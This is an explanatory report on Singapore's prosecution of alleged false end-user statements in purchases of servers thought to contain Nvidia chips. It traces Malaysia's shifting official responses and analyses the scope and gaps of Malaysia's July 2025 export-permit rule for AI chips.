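# Malaysia's role and response in the 2025 Singapore Nvidia server case

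## What was the Singapore case, and how did Malaysia come into it?

The Singapore case is a police investigation into false statements that buyers allegedly made when ordering computer servers that may have contained Nvidia chips under US export control. It began in February 2025, and by mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. Malaysia is involved because the servers went there from Singapore, as Singapore's government has said since March 2025. Whether they stayed in Malaysia has not been publicly established.

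### Chips, servers and end users

An AI server is a computer built to train or run large AI models. It sits in a data-centre rack and usually contains several advanced AI chips, which are processors powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate the market, leaves much of the server-building to other companies. Gao and Hawkins (2025) write in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that firms such as Dell, Super Micro Computer and Hewlett Packard Enterprise usually make the servers and sell them to data-centre operators around the world, either directly or through intermediaries.

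In 2022 the US government restricted the sale of high-performance AI chips to China (Chua, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, 2025). The controls still apply after goods leave the United States, so a lawful sale to a buyer in Southeast Asia can become a violation if someone later sends the server to China. Suppliers therefore need to know the end user, the company that will use the goods, and they depend heavily on what the buyer tells them.

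Three trade terms recur in the case. Re-export means sending imported goods out of the country again. Transshipment means moving goods from one carrier to another in one country while they are on their way to a different one. Diversion means sending goods to a user or country other than the one declared. Goods can be diverted without going to China or even crossing a second border. For example, a server in a Malaysian data centre has been diverted if a company other than the declared one is running it.

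Singapore was already under suspicion before the police acted. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers there, yet Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. The gap may be innocent, since a company can pay in one country for goods it wants in another, but it also shows that a billing address is weak evidence of where chips end up. US officials were meanwhile investigating whether DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose model had shaken technology shares that January, had obtained restricted chips through third parties in Singapore. Chua reports that Nvidia said it had no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained any controlled products from there.

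### The raids and the minister's map

An anonymous tip-off prompted the investigation. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The police were investigating 22 individuals and companies. Singapore Customs was separately examining whether anyone had broken customs or import and export laws.

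Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were executives of Aperia, a Singapore technology business. Li Ming allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, gave the first official account of the servers' route on 3 March. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to Singapore-based companies, and the servers had then gone from Singapore to Malaysia. Shanmugam did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. He said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had gone elsewhere from Malaysia, but he declined to speculate about where, and he had no figure for how many servers there were. Officials had assessed that the servers might contain Nvidia chips,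 which he said was "the highest I can put it at".

Shanmugam also denied that Singapore was acting for Washington. He said the tip-off had not come from any government and the United States had made no request. Singapore had asked both the United States and Malaysia for information, because the suppliers had American links and any record of the servers being shipped onward would be in Malaysia. Malaysia opened its own inquiry.

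Days later, on 6 March, prosecutors brought a second fraud charge against Wei and Woon over statements to Super Micro, and amended the first to identify Dell as the supplier. They charged Li under the Computer Misuse Act over access to a company bank account.

A week later prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to a Reuters report carried by The Edge Malaysia as *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer responded that he wanted to see proof of the value. A law firm's note, Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, attributes about US$250 million of the total to the alleged fraud by Wei and Woon. The US$390 million is the best available measure of scale, but it is a prosecution figure for transactions, and nobody has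 published a valuation of the servers that reached Malaysia. It also predates the 2026 charges, which added another supplier to the case.

### How the alleged fraud worked

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of the Aperia Group conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the end user of servers sought by Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech or Aperia Cloud Services (II). Prosecutors say that this was false. The Super Micro charge of March 2025 describes the alleged lie slightly differently, as an assurance that the goods would not pass to anyone outside the authorised consignee or end users.

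Such a statement is criminal because of its effect on the supplier. At the press conference, Shanmugam defined fraud as making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have. The offence falls under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, and each charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

Prosecutors first accused Li of telling Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user. The July 2026 charges allege more specifically that in November 2023 he said Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to others, and that he was its employee. Police believe he controlled the company.

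Singapore brought the case as fraud because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore would enforce export-control regimes agreed among many countries, but had no legal obligation to enforce those of a single country. The government still expects companies to take foreign controls into account and has said that it does not condone using Singapore to evade them. A false end user would matter to Dell or Super Micro because of US law, but the charge itself is based on the deception.

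As the police describe the fraud charges, prosecutors do not have to prove that the servers held controlled chips or that anyone shipped them to China. A court could therefore convict even if no one traced the servers beyond Malaysia. Evidence of where they went would still help to show that a statement about their user was false, and the police have looked for it.

Shanmugam said on 3 March that customs-related documents might have contained inaccurate statements about the servers' ultimate destination. If so, Singapore's own agencies would also have been deceived. None of the charges that the police set out in July 2026 is under the customs or import and export laws.

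### The charges of 2026

Prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International, on 2 April 2026, after more than a year without a new defendant. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) accuses her of conspiring with Wei and Woon to make false statements to Dell about the end user.

The July charges added Asus to the suppliers and, for the first time in the investigation, named companies as defendants. Wei, Woon and Lim now faced eight fraud charges each. The three Aperia companies faced eight between them, and Luxuriate Your Life faced two. Prosecutors also charged the three Aperia officers with money laundering and accused Li of fraudulent trading, among other offences. The police blocked the disposal of a property valued at about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

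Wei and the Aperia companies deny wrongdoing. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that their lawyers said on 6 July that they would contest every charge, and asked the authorities to consider "regulatory flux". The lawyers said the transactions involved suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere and had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions. This suggests a defence based on how unsettled the export rules were in 2023 and 2024, though it does not directly address whether the statements about the end user were true.

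In November the case widened from companies that bought servers from the suppliers to companies that allegedly bought them from Aperia. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced charges on 13 November against Shi Bingzhe and two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), police allege that the firms obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, with reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the benefits of Aperia International's alleged fraud. Superphi faces six counts and NJ Global faces 35. Shi, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global, faces 41 counts for allegedly consenting to the companies' offences.

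Press accounts disagree about what these charges are. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) calls them money-laundering offences in one sentence and consent to "fraud by false representation" in the next. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as consent to money laundering by the two companies. Tan's *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (2026) mentions a charge of acquiring the benefits of criminal conduct. It also dates the hearing to 12 November, while the others give 13 November.

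The laundering account is better supported. EconoTimes says the charges fall under Singapore's 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime. Both EconoTimes and AsiaOne give the maximum sentence as ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000 per count, which matches what the police gave in July for laundering under that law. Fraud carries up to 20 years. The alleged proceeds here are the servers themselves.

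The figure of 917 is the first substantial count of servers to emerge from the case. Aperia International allegedly passed these servers to other firms, which bears directly on the claim that an Aperia company would be the end user. The reported charges do not establish where Superphi and NJ Global sent them, so 917 is not necessarily the number that reached Malaysia. Shi and the two firms are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

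### Megaspeed and the requests to Washington

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud-computing company that the United States has blacklisted, came under investigation in the same operation of February 2025, on suspicion of false declarations in the purchase of servers, but has not appeared among the defendants. The government set out its position on 12 November 2026 in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

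According to the ministry, Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025. That day the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, visited the company for a post-shipment check, which is meant to verify that exported goods are where they should be. Singapore police interviewed Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, the same day and impounded her passport.

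In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that she had committed any offence over the suspected declarations. They did find that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

That decision did not clear Megaspeed. The ministry said that the investigation into the company and six other individuals was continuing, and that none of the six had been in Singapore since it began. When charges were announced the following day, Megaspeed was not among the six companies then before the courts, which were the three Aperia firms, Luxuriate Your Life, Superphi and NJ Global.

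In the same statement, the government said the route has been hard to establish because police could not rely on what companies had declared in Singapore and needed records from the countries where the servers originated and ended up. Police particularly wanted information about Super Micro, which the ministry said had provided "limited cooperation". Police and prosecutors raised this with US authorities on 7 July 2025 and asked for help. From September 2025, police repeated the request several times to the US Department of Justice and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but by November 2026 they had received only limited information or assistance about the company.

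This is Singapore's account, published while its handling of Megaspeed was under scrutiny. The account is still awkward, because Super Micro is one of the suppliers that the accused allegedly deceived. The ministry said it had also sought information from destination jurisdictions, but did not say what it had received from Malaysia.

The ministry disclosed little more about the route than Shanmugam had 20 months earlier. It said companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without the servers entering the Singapore market. Police were investigating whether the servers had then gone from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. The ministry did not break down the shipments between Megaspeed and the companies already charged, so the table below covers the whole investigation.

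| Link in the route | What the record contains | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Dell and Super Micro supplied servers to Singapore-based companies | Officially stated | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| Supplier | Aperia officers also deceived a third supplier, Asus | Alleged | Singapore Police Force |
| Supplier | The servers contained Nvidia chips under US export control | Unknown; officials assessed that they might | Ministry of Home Affairs |
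| Singapore buyer | Aperia officers falsely named a group company as the end user | Alleged | Singapore Police Force |
| Singapore buyer | Li falsely said that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them out | Alleged | Singapore Police Force |
| Singapore buyer | Superphi and NJ Global obtained 917 servers from Aperia International | Alleged | EconoTimes |
| Malaysia | Servers went from Singapore to Malaysia | Officially stated | Ministry of Home Affairs |
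| Malaysia | Who received the servers there, and how many arrived | Unknown; absent from Singapore's statements | Ministry of Home Affairs |
| Onward destination | Whether the servers left Malaysia, and for which country | Unknown; under police investigation | Ministry of Home Affairs |

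## What did Malaysia's government say and investigate?

Malaysia has been looking into the servers since March 2025 but does not appear to have published any finding on whether they arrived, who received them or whether they left. Ministers have mostly said they had seen no evidence of wrongdoing, but their statements covered different things, and some came only days after an inquiry had begun.

### The first inquiry, March 2025

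Malaysia's government first responded on the evening of 3 March 2025, hours after Shanmugam announced that the servers had gone to Malaysia. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI), which runs Malaysia's export controls, said it was investigating the allegation and would comment once it had more details, according to Bernama's *MITI Investigating Allegation Nvidia's AI Chips Moved To Malaysia From Singapore* (2025). The ministry was answering reporters' questions and offered no evidence of its own.

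Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then the MITI minister, sounded more reassuring the next day. He told CNBC there was no information that data-centre companies in Malaysia, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were "not using the chips that they are supposed to be using". The Star's *Malaysia data centre market shaken by Singapore's chip smuggling probe* reports that he also promised "necessary action" if the smuggling claims proved true. He said that police and Customs were investigating, and that the authorities were talking to data-centre firms to find out whether the servers had reached the right parties.

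The companies he named were not the ones in the Singapore case, which concerned much smaller buyers. One obvious place to look for those buyers' servers was a 15-megawatt data centre in Kuala Lumpur owned by the property developer Exsim. Industry sources told the press that Aperia Cloud, part of the group whose executives Singapore had just charged, was a major customer there, and a financial executive said Aperia had committed to take more than 10 megawatts. This gives Aperia a plausible business reason to send servers to Malaysia, but it does not show that any were running there. Exsim did not respond to questions.

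Late on 4 March, MITI said the government was trying to establish "whether Malaysian laws had been breached" in the alleged shipment. Malaysia did not require a permit to import AI chips, and did not require one to send US-origin chips out of the country until July 2025, so investigators might have traced every server and still found no breach of Malaysian law.

Tengku Zafrul went further in the Senate on 6 March, saying there were "no findings or reports" that the matter "actually exists". It is unclear which matter he meant. Bernama's *No Finding, Report On Malaysia's Link In Nvidia Chip Fraud Case* took him to mean the transfer of Nvidia chips from Singapore to Malaysia. If so, he was casting doubt on a route that Singapore's government had described three days earlier and has since confirmed, though it had said then only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. But a senator had asked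 him how the government would stop companies from re-exporting restricted chips through Malaysia to China. If he was answering that question, he meant only that nobody had shown an onward shipment, and Singapore did not claim to know of one either. Either way, the inquiry was only days old, so its lack of findings proves little.

He told the Senate that MITI was working with the police, Customs, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission and "parties from the United States". On 26 March he named the same three Malaysian agencies as MITI's partners but did not mention the US parties. According to Malay Mail, he said the case was still under investigation and the media would be told of any updates.

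This inquiry has no known published result. A joint data-centre task force first met on 6 March, but the government had announced it the day before Singapore's raids, mainly to deal with investment, energy, infrastructure and regulation.

### The hard drives, June 2025

A second inquiry followed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to use the data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and then take the models back to China.

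MITI responded on 18 June that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken a domestic law or regulation. According to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), the ministry said that servers with Nvidia and other AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal. These positions are hard to reconcile, because it is unclear which Malaysian export control a tenant could break by using servers that were not controlled goods.

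The allegation was about using chips inside Malaysia, not moving them out. A company trains an AI model by running large amounts of data through the chips to produce weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Because the data and weights are computer files, a company can bring the data into Malaysia, rent servers there and take the weights home while the chips stay there. With remote access, it can do the same over a network without sending anyone.

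Re-exporting the chips usually leaves shipping records and a customs declaration, which investigators can compare with the import records. Local use by a foreign customer leaves rental contracts, payments and computer logs, which Customs would not normally see. A rule on exporting chips does not cover local use, because no chip crosses the border. The Chinese company can still get much of the computing power that Washington wanted to deny it.

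Because of this distinction, a minister could correctly say that no chips had left Malaysia even if a Chinese company was using all of them. MITI does not appear to have announced the results of its check into the hard drives.

### Speedmatrix, November 2026

The government drew the same distinction in its answers about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed. Megaspeed was suspected of channelling restricted Nvidia chips to China. It denied this in a statement on 23 December 2025, saying that institutions including BIS, MITI and Nvidia had carried out "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit chip transfers.

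Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed came under renewed scrutiny in early November 2026. On 10 November, Johari Abdul Ghani, by then the minister in charge of MITI, said Malaysia had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix because nobody had given his ministry evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. He said the ministry would assess credible evidence or a formal request from a foreign authority if it received either. Chuah (2026), in *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*, reports that MITI had not yet answered questions about whether it had made the inspections Megaspeed cited, or what they had found.

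Two days later Johari said the government had no plans to investigate. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) quotes him as saying that if Speedmatrix was buying chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". Astro Awani's *Malaysia sedia bekerjasama dalam siasatan Speedmatrix jika terima permohonan rasmi* (2026), a fuller account in Malay, reports that he added that if there were restrictions on re-exporting the chips, the government would need to look into that. He also invited anyone with a case to come and inspect.

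On 13 November, a day after Singapore's account of its own Megaspeed investigation, MITI said it was working with Customs to determine whether any chips imported by the companies had been re-exported and, if so, whether this had complied with Malaysian law. The ministry had moved from waiting for evidence to checking records itself.

The ministry also said that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026) points out that the ministry did not say what it had not cleared them of. *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed* (Tan, 2026) quotes the ministry as saying that "any verification visits" were part of its regular monitoring and did not mean that a company had been cleared. This contradicts the impression Megaspeed had given, but not necessarily its claim that MITI had inspected its sites. The ministry did not confirm particular visits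 or report what its officers saw.

AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reports that, according to MITI, Speedmatrix was a tenant in Malaysian data centres and brought in its own servers and chips, for which it needed no import permit. The ministry said that Malaysia did not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but expected companies to take them into account, which is also Singapore's position. It added that giving Customs false information about such goods was a serious offence under the Customs Act 1967.

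The customs offence could matter because many of the imports in question came before the permit requirement began in July 2025. According to Chuah, Speedmatrix reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. Any of those chips that left Malaysia after the requirement began would have needed a permit. For chips that left earlier, investigators would need another ground, such as a false declaration. The shipments alone don't show whether any chips left Malaysia.

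Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim also spoke on 13 November. The Star's *No indication AI chips were exported from Malaysia in NVIDIA-Megaspeed case* (2026) reports that he said there had been no indication that chips linked to the matter had left the country. MITI had only just announced its checks with Customs, so he could only have been describing what the government knew at that point.

### An investigation since April 2025?

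On 14 November the home minister, Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, gave an account that was hard to reconcile with Johari's. He said police had opened an investigation in April 2025 into American allegations that companies were diverting advanced AI chips through Malaysia. Police were examining whether the country had become a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved.

The police were working under the Strategic Trade Act (STA), the 2010 law that controls the export, transshipment and transit of sensitive goods. The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026) lists the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and Customs among the other agencies involved. MITI was the lead agency. Because the central bank and the tax authority were involved, investigators seem to have been following payments as well as goods,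 though Saifuddin did not describe their work.

He did not name Speedmatrix in the reported remarks, so Johari could have been right that there was no investigation into that company, even if police were investigating diversion more widely. But MITI was the lead agency in the police case, and Saifuddin said the ministry had received updates, so it is odd that its minister did not mention the case when reporters asked about Speedmatrix.

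It is also unclear how the April investigation relates to the inquiry that MITI announced in March 2025. They involve some of the same agencies, and Saifuddin said police had acted as soon as the allegations surfaced, which suggests that one grew out of the other. But he said the allegations were American, while MITI had been responding to Singapore. When asked about the evidence, he said the inquiries were complex and had several layers. AsiaOne's *A secret transit hub for Nvidia AI chips?* (2026) notes that he did not say whether police had found anything to support the allegations.

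By 18 November, Reuters was describing Speedmatrix as under investigation. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the sentence "Malaysia is investigating the local unit", which is Reuters' own wording rather than a quotation from an official. The description is consistent with the checks MITI had announced five days earlier. Johari was still cautious on 18 November. He said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence that data-centre tenants had traded or re-exported chips in violation of US rules, and that it would need names and shipping manifests before it could proceed. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Megaspeed again denied the allegations.

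His deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament on 19 November that Malaysia would conduct its own review of whether chips "brought into or routed through" the country had been re-exported and whether the shipments had complied with local law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). As described, the review covers more than Speedmatrix and could include the servers in the Singapore case.

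No outcome had emerged by early December. On 30 November Johari urged Nvidia to be more open about its buyers, saying Malaysia needed this to enforce its rules, and told data-centre operators to avoid seven companies that the United States had sanctioned. Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026) also quotes him as calling "backdoor" deals unacceptable.

A day later, he acknowledged that the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers in the country (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026). He was explaining why Malaysia was struggling to enforce new US rules, but the admission also weakens the earlier assurances. Without such records, the government would find it hard to notice missing chips. Customs can check export declarations, but a smuggler could avoid making one or describe the goods falsely.

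### Did Singapore ask Malaysia for help?

Malaysia and Singapore also appear to disagree about whether Singapore asked for assistance. On 12 November 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said that the country had "sought information from the US and other destination jurisdictions" for its investigations. Anwar said the next day that Malaysia had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States, though it would "of course, collaborate" (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

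The Singapore ministry's statement about the request appears to mean Malaysia, since the ministry had just explained that the servers went there, but it does not name the country. The ministry gave no date for the request and did not say which agency received it or in what form. Shanmugam had said explicitly in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information, but his remark concerned the servers in the case as a whole.

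Anwar denied only that there had been formal requests, in answer to questions about Megaspeed and chips leaving Malaysia. Johari's denial on 12 November was narrower still, because he had been asked about formal requests to investigate Speedmatrix.

Both governments can therefore be telling the truth. Police and customs agencies often exchange information directly, without the written application for legal assistance that "formal request" usually implies. Singapore might also have asked about Aperia or another buyer rather than Megaspeed, or asked for shipping records without asking Malaysia to investigate anyone. The statements would conflict only if Singapore had made a formal request that covered Megaspeed's chips. Neither government appears to have published correspondence showing whether Singapore made such a request.

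Anwar's statement does not mean that nobody had approached Malaysia. The next day, Saifuddin said the United States had raised its complaint through MITI, which was responsible for replying. As early as March 2025, Tengku Zafrul had said that American parties were taking part in the inquiry.

Malaysia also does not seem to have needed a formal request to act. If Anwar was right that none had arrived, the police opened their April 2025 investigation and MITI began checking Speedmatrix's chips without one.

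## What does the July 2025 permit requirement do, and what does it leave out?

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export advanced US-origin AI chips or ship them through the country. The requirement does not cover importing the chips, reselling them inside Malaysia or renting foreign customers remote access to them. It is also unclear whether an ordinary commercial export needs a permit at all, because MITI based the requirement on a law against weapons of mass destruction.

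### The law behind the permit

MITI's *FAQ* traces the Strategic Trade Act to a 2004 UN Security Council resolution, which asked member states to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The Act took effect in January 2011 and does not cover imports.

A company needs a permit to export goods on the Strategic Items List, whoever the buyer is. MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a set of slides for exporters, describes the list as based on the European Union's. The list includes some electronics and computers as well as arms and nuclear materials.

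Section 12 of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010), the catch-all control, covers goods that are not on the list. An exporter must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting such goods if it knows or has reason to believe that someone will or may use them for a "restricted activity", or if the authorities have told it of such a risk. A restricted activity means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or doing business with people who do. Once notified, the authorities can stop the export or allow it, with or without a permit.

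MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) put advanced AI chips under section 12. The controller is the official who administers the Act. Section 12 already applied to any unlisted goods, so even before July 2025 an exporter who knew that chips were going to a missile programme had to give notice. The directive added a technical definition of the chips and a procedure for shipping them.

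Some chips may have needed a permit already. The law firm Baker McKenzie advised exporters to check whether their chips were on the Strategic Items List, since listed chips would need a permit regardless of the directive. MITI evidently thought most were not listed, since it had said in June 2025 that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods.

### Which chips and servers count

The directive covers any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. To calculate this score, an exporter doubles the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second, because each operation is both a multiplication and an addition, and then multiplies the result by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that performs 150 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800.

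Less powerful chips can also be covered if they pack enough computing into a small area. Under the directive, a chip's "performance density" is its score divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is covered if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip that scores 2,000 meets this threshold if its area is 300 square millimetres (a density of about 6.7), but not if its area is 1,000 square millimetres (a density of 2). Some chips of intermediate density are also covered, starting at 1.6 for scores of at least 2,400 and at 3.2 for scores of at least 1,600. Chips that score below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

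The directive also covers any computer, including a server, that contains at least one chip meeting these limits. If the servers in the Singapore case held such chips, exporting those servers from Malaysia today would come under the directive, just as exporting the chips alone would.

Baker McKenzie notes that the main chip category mirrors the equivalent US category. MITI's public announcement referred only to US-origin chips, but the directive does not mention origin, so it also covers chips from other countries if they are powerful enough.

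### From notice to permit

Anyone who intends to export or tranship the chips, or bring them in transit, must give notice. The directive is addressed to intermediaries and freight forwarders as well as exporters. MITI's *Announcements* (2025) includes a workshop invitation telling forwarders that the directive created "a legal liability" for them, so a logistics firm cannot safely leave compliance to its client.

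MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* sets out the procedure. The company checks its product against the technical limits, fills in an assessment form and emails it to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment. On the form, the company lists the model and number of chips, the end user, the intended use, the route and the final destination. It also states whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned or flagged that end user. The secretariat then tells the company whether it needs a permit.

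A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification. MITI's FAQ lists a missing required foreign approval among the grounds for refusing a permit, so a company without a required American licence is unlikely to get a Malaysian permit. MITI refuses to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but the permit rules give US law more weight in Malaysia than that refusal suggests.

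An individual who knowingly breaks the notification rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. These maximums drop by half for someone who acted without intent or knowledge. The 2010 bill had set the same figures as minimum penalties.

Enforcement at the border depends heavily on what exporters declare. Exporters state on customs forms whether their goods fall under the Act, and officers can make spot checks and ask for technical specifications. According to the FAQ, Customs will let an export go ahead while officials evaluate the goods, so a server could leave the country before anyone established that it needed a permit. If an exporter lied to Customs, prosecutors could use the separate Customs Act offence without having to show that section 12 applied.

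### All exports, or only suspicious ones?

MITI's announcement of 14 July, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), said that "all exports, tranships and transits" of the chips needed a permit. The directive issued the same day is narrower, requiring notice only from someone who knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the chips are for a restricted activity. It provides for a permit after that notice. MITI's guideline is closer to the announcement. It does not mention suspicion and tells companies to submit the form whenever a product meets the technical limits or they cannot tell whether it does.

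*Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction does not have to give notice. The firm said it remained to be seen whether MITI would demand notice in every case. Baker McKenzie also read the directive as depending on a weapons link, and wondered how closely MITI would examine other exports, including sales to Chinese technology companies for AI. A third firm, DNH, described both the general permit requirement and the suspicion test but did not reconcile them.

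The narrow reading fits the text better. The offence is a breach of section 12(1), so a prosecutor would presumably have to show that the section's conditions were met, whatever the announcement said. MITI also used almost the same wording for ball bearings in December 2024, and it is unlikely to have meant to require notice of every ball bearing leaving Malaysia.

Even so, the narrow reading covers more than shipments to weapons factories. A restricted activity includes transactions with people engaged in weapons work, so a sale to a company known to supply a missile programme could require notice even if the company wanted the servers for something else. The duty to give notice also applies if MITI tells an exporter that it sees a risk.

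The ministry has continued to describe the rule broadly. Tan reports that in November 2026 it said exporting, re-exporting, transhipping or transiting high-performance US AI chips had required a permit since July 2025. No court appears to have ruled on the point. A cautious company will probably submit the form anyway, since waiting 30 days is better than risking prosecution. The doubt is more useful to someone who has already shipped servers to a commercial AI company in China without telling MITI. Under the narrow reading, that sale may not break section 12, even though it is one of the main kinds that US controls are meant to stop.

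### Three invented shipments

In each of the following hypothetical cases, the servers contain American chips above the directive's limits, and all events take place after 14 July 2025.

| Invented case | MITI's announcement | The directive's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Servers pass through a Malaysian port on their way to a third country | Permit needed | Notice needed if the shipper knows or suspects a weapons link; a permit is needed if MITI lets the shipment proceed |
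| A company imports servers for a Johor data centre | No permit | No notice or permit |
| The company later sells those servers abroad | Permit needed | Same test as for the port |
| Servers stay in Johor while a Chinese customer uses them remotely | No permit | No notice or permit |

Servers are transshipped when a forwarder unloads them from one ship and loads them onto another under a single bill of lading for the whole journey. Sending them through a free commercial zone would not avoid the permit requirement, because Malaysia waives the permit for many listed goods that pass through such a zone within 30 days, but not for unlisted goods covered by section 12. The Act does not apply to a foreign ship that merely exercises its right of passage through Malaysian waters with servers on board.

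The second company needs no permit to bring its servers to Johor, because Malaysia did not require one for importing AI chips as of November 2026. It could also sell them to another Malaysian company without a permit, since goods must physically leave the country to count as an export. Whoever eventually ships them abroad is subject to the permit rule, which applies based on the date the servers leave Malaysia rather than the date they arrived. Several local sales could make it hard to connect the original importer with the eventual exporter. In its guideline, MITI tells companies to watch for shell companies, large deals with new or unknown firms, and data centres ordering unusually many chips without a clear purpose.

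In the third case the servers never move, so nobody exports them. The Chinese customer sends data in and takes results out, and the Act's definition of export includes transmitting technology abroad. But the directive lists only hardware, and MITI's FAQ says that technology is controlled only if it is on the Strategic Items List or is needed to develop, produce or use something on it. An ordinary AI model trained in Johor would not normally meet that test. The Act could still apply if the data-centre operator knew that the customer was designing a missile, because it separately bans technical assistance for restricted activities.

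### Why Malaysia acted in July 2025

MITI said it was closing "regulatory gaps" while it considered adding the chips to the Strategic Items List. It also told companies to comply with their international obligations so they would avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreign businesses that deal with sanctioned parties. The announcement did not mention the Singapore case.

American pressure on Malaysia had been public for months before the permit requirement. Jaiswal (2025), in *Malaysia to tighten semiconductor regulations under US pressure, FT reports*, relays a March 2025 interview in which Tengku Zafrul said that Washington wanted Malaysia to "monitor every shipment" of Nvidia chips entering the country, to be sure that servers reached the right data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Malaysia was already planning tighter rules at the time. In early July,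 reports emerged that the United States was considering restricting AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. MITI announced the permit requirement about a week later (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

MITI had reasons of its own. It had been reviewing the Act since 2023, and the ball-bearing directive shows that it was already using section 12 this way before the police raids in Singapore. This explains why the ministry had a suitable tool ready, but not why it applied that tool to AI chips in July 2025. American pressure is the most likely reason, given the timing, the borrowed chip definition and the announcement's focus on US-origin goods. The Singapore case probably added to that pressure by giving both governments an example of servers whose destination nobody could confirm. The US State Department's export-control programme helped MITI run a workshop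 on the directive in October 2025.

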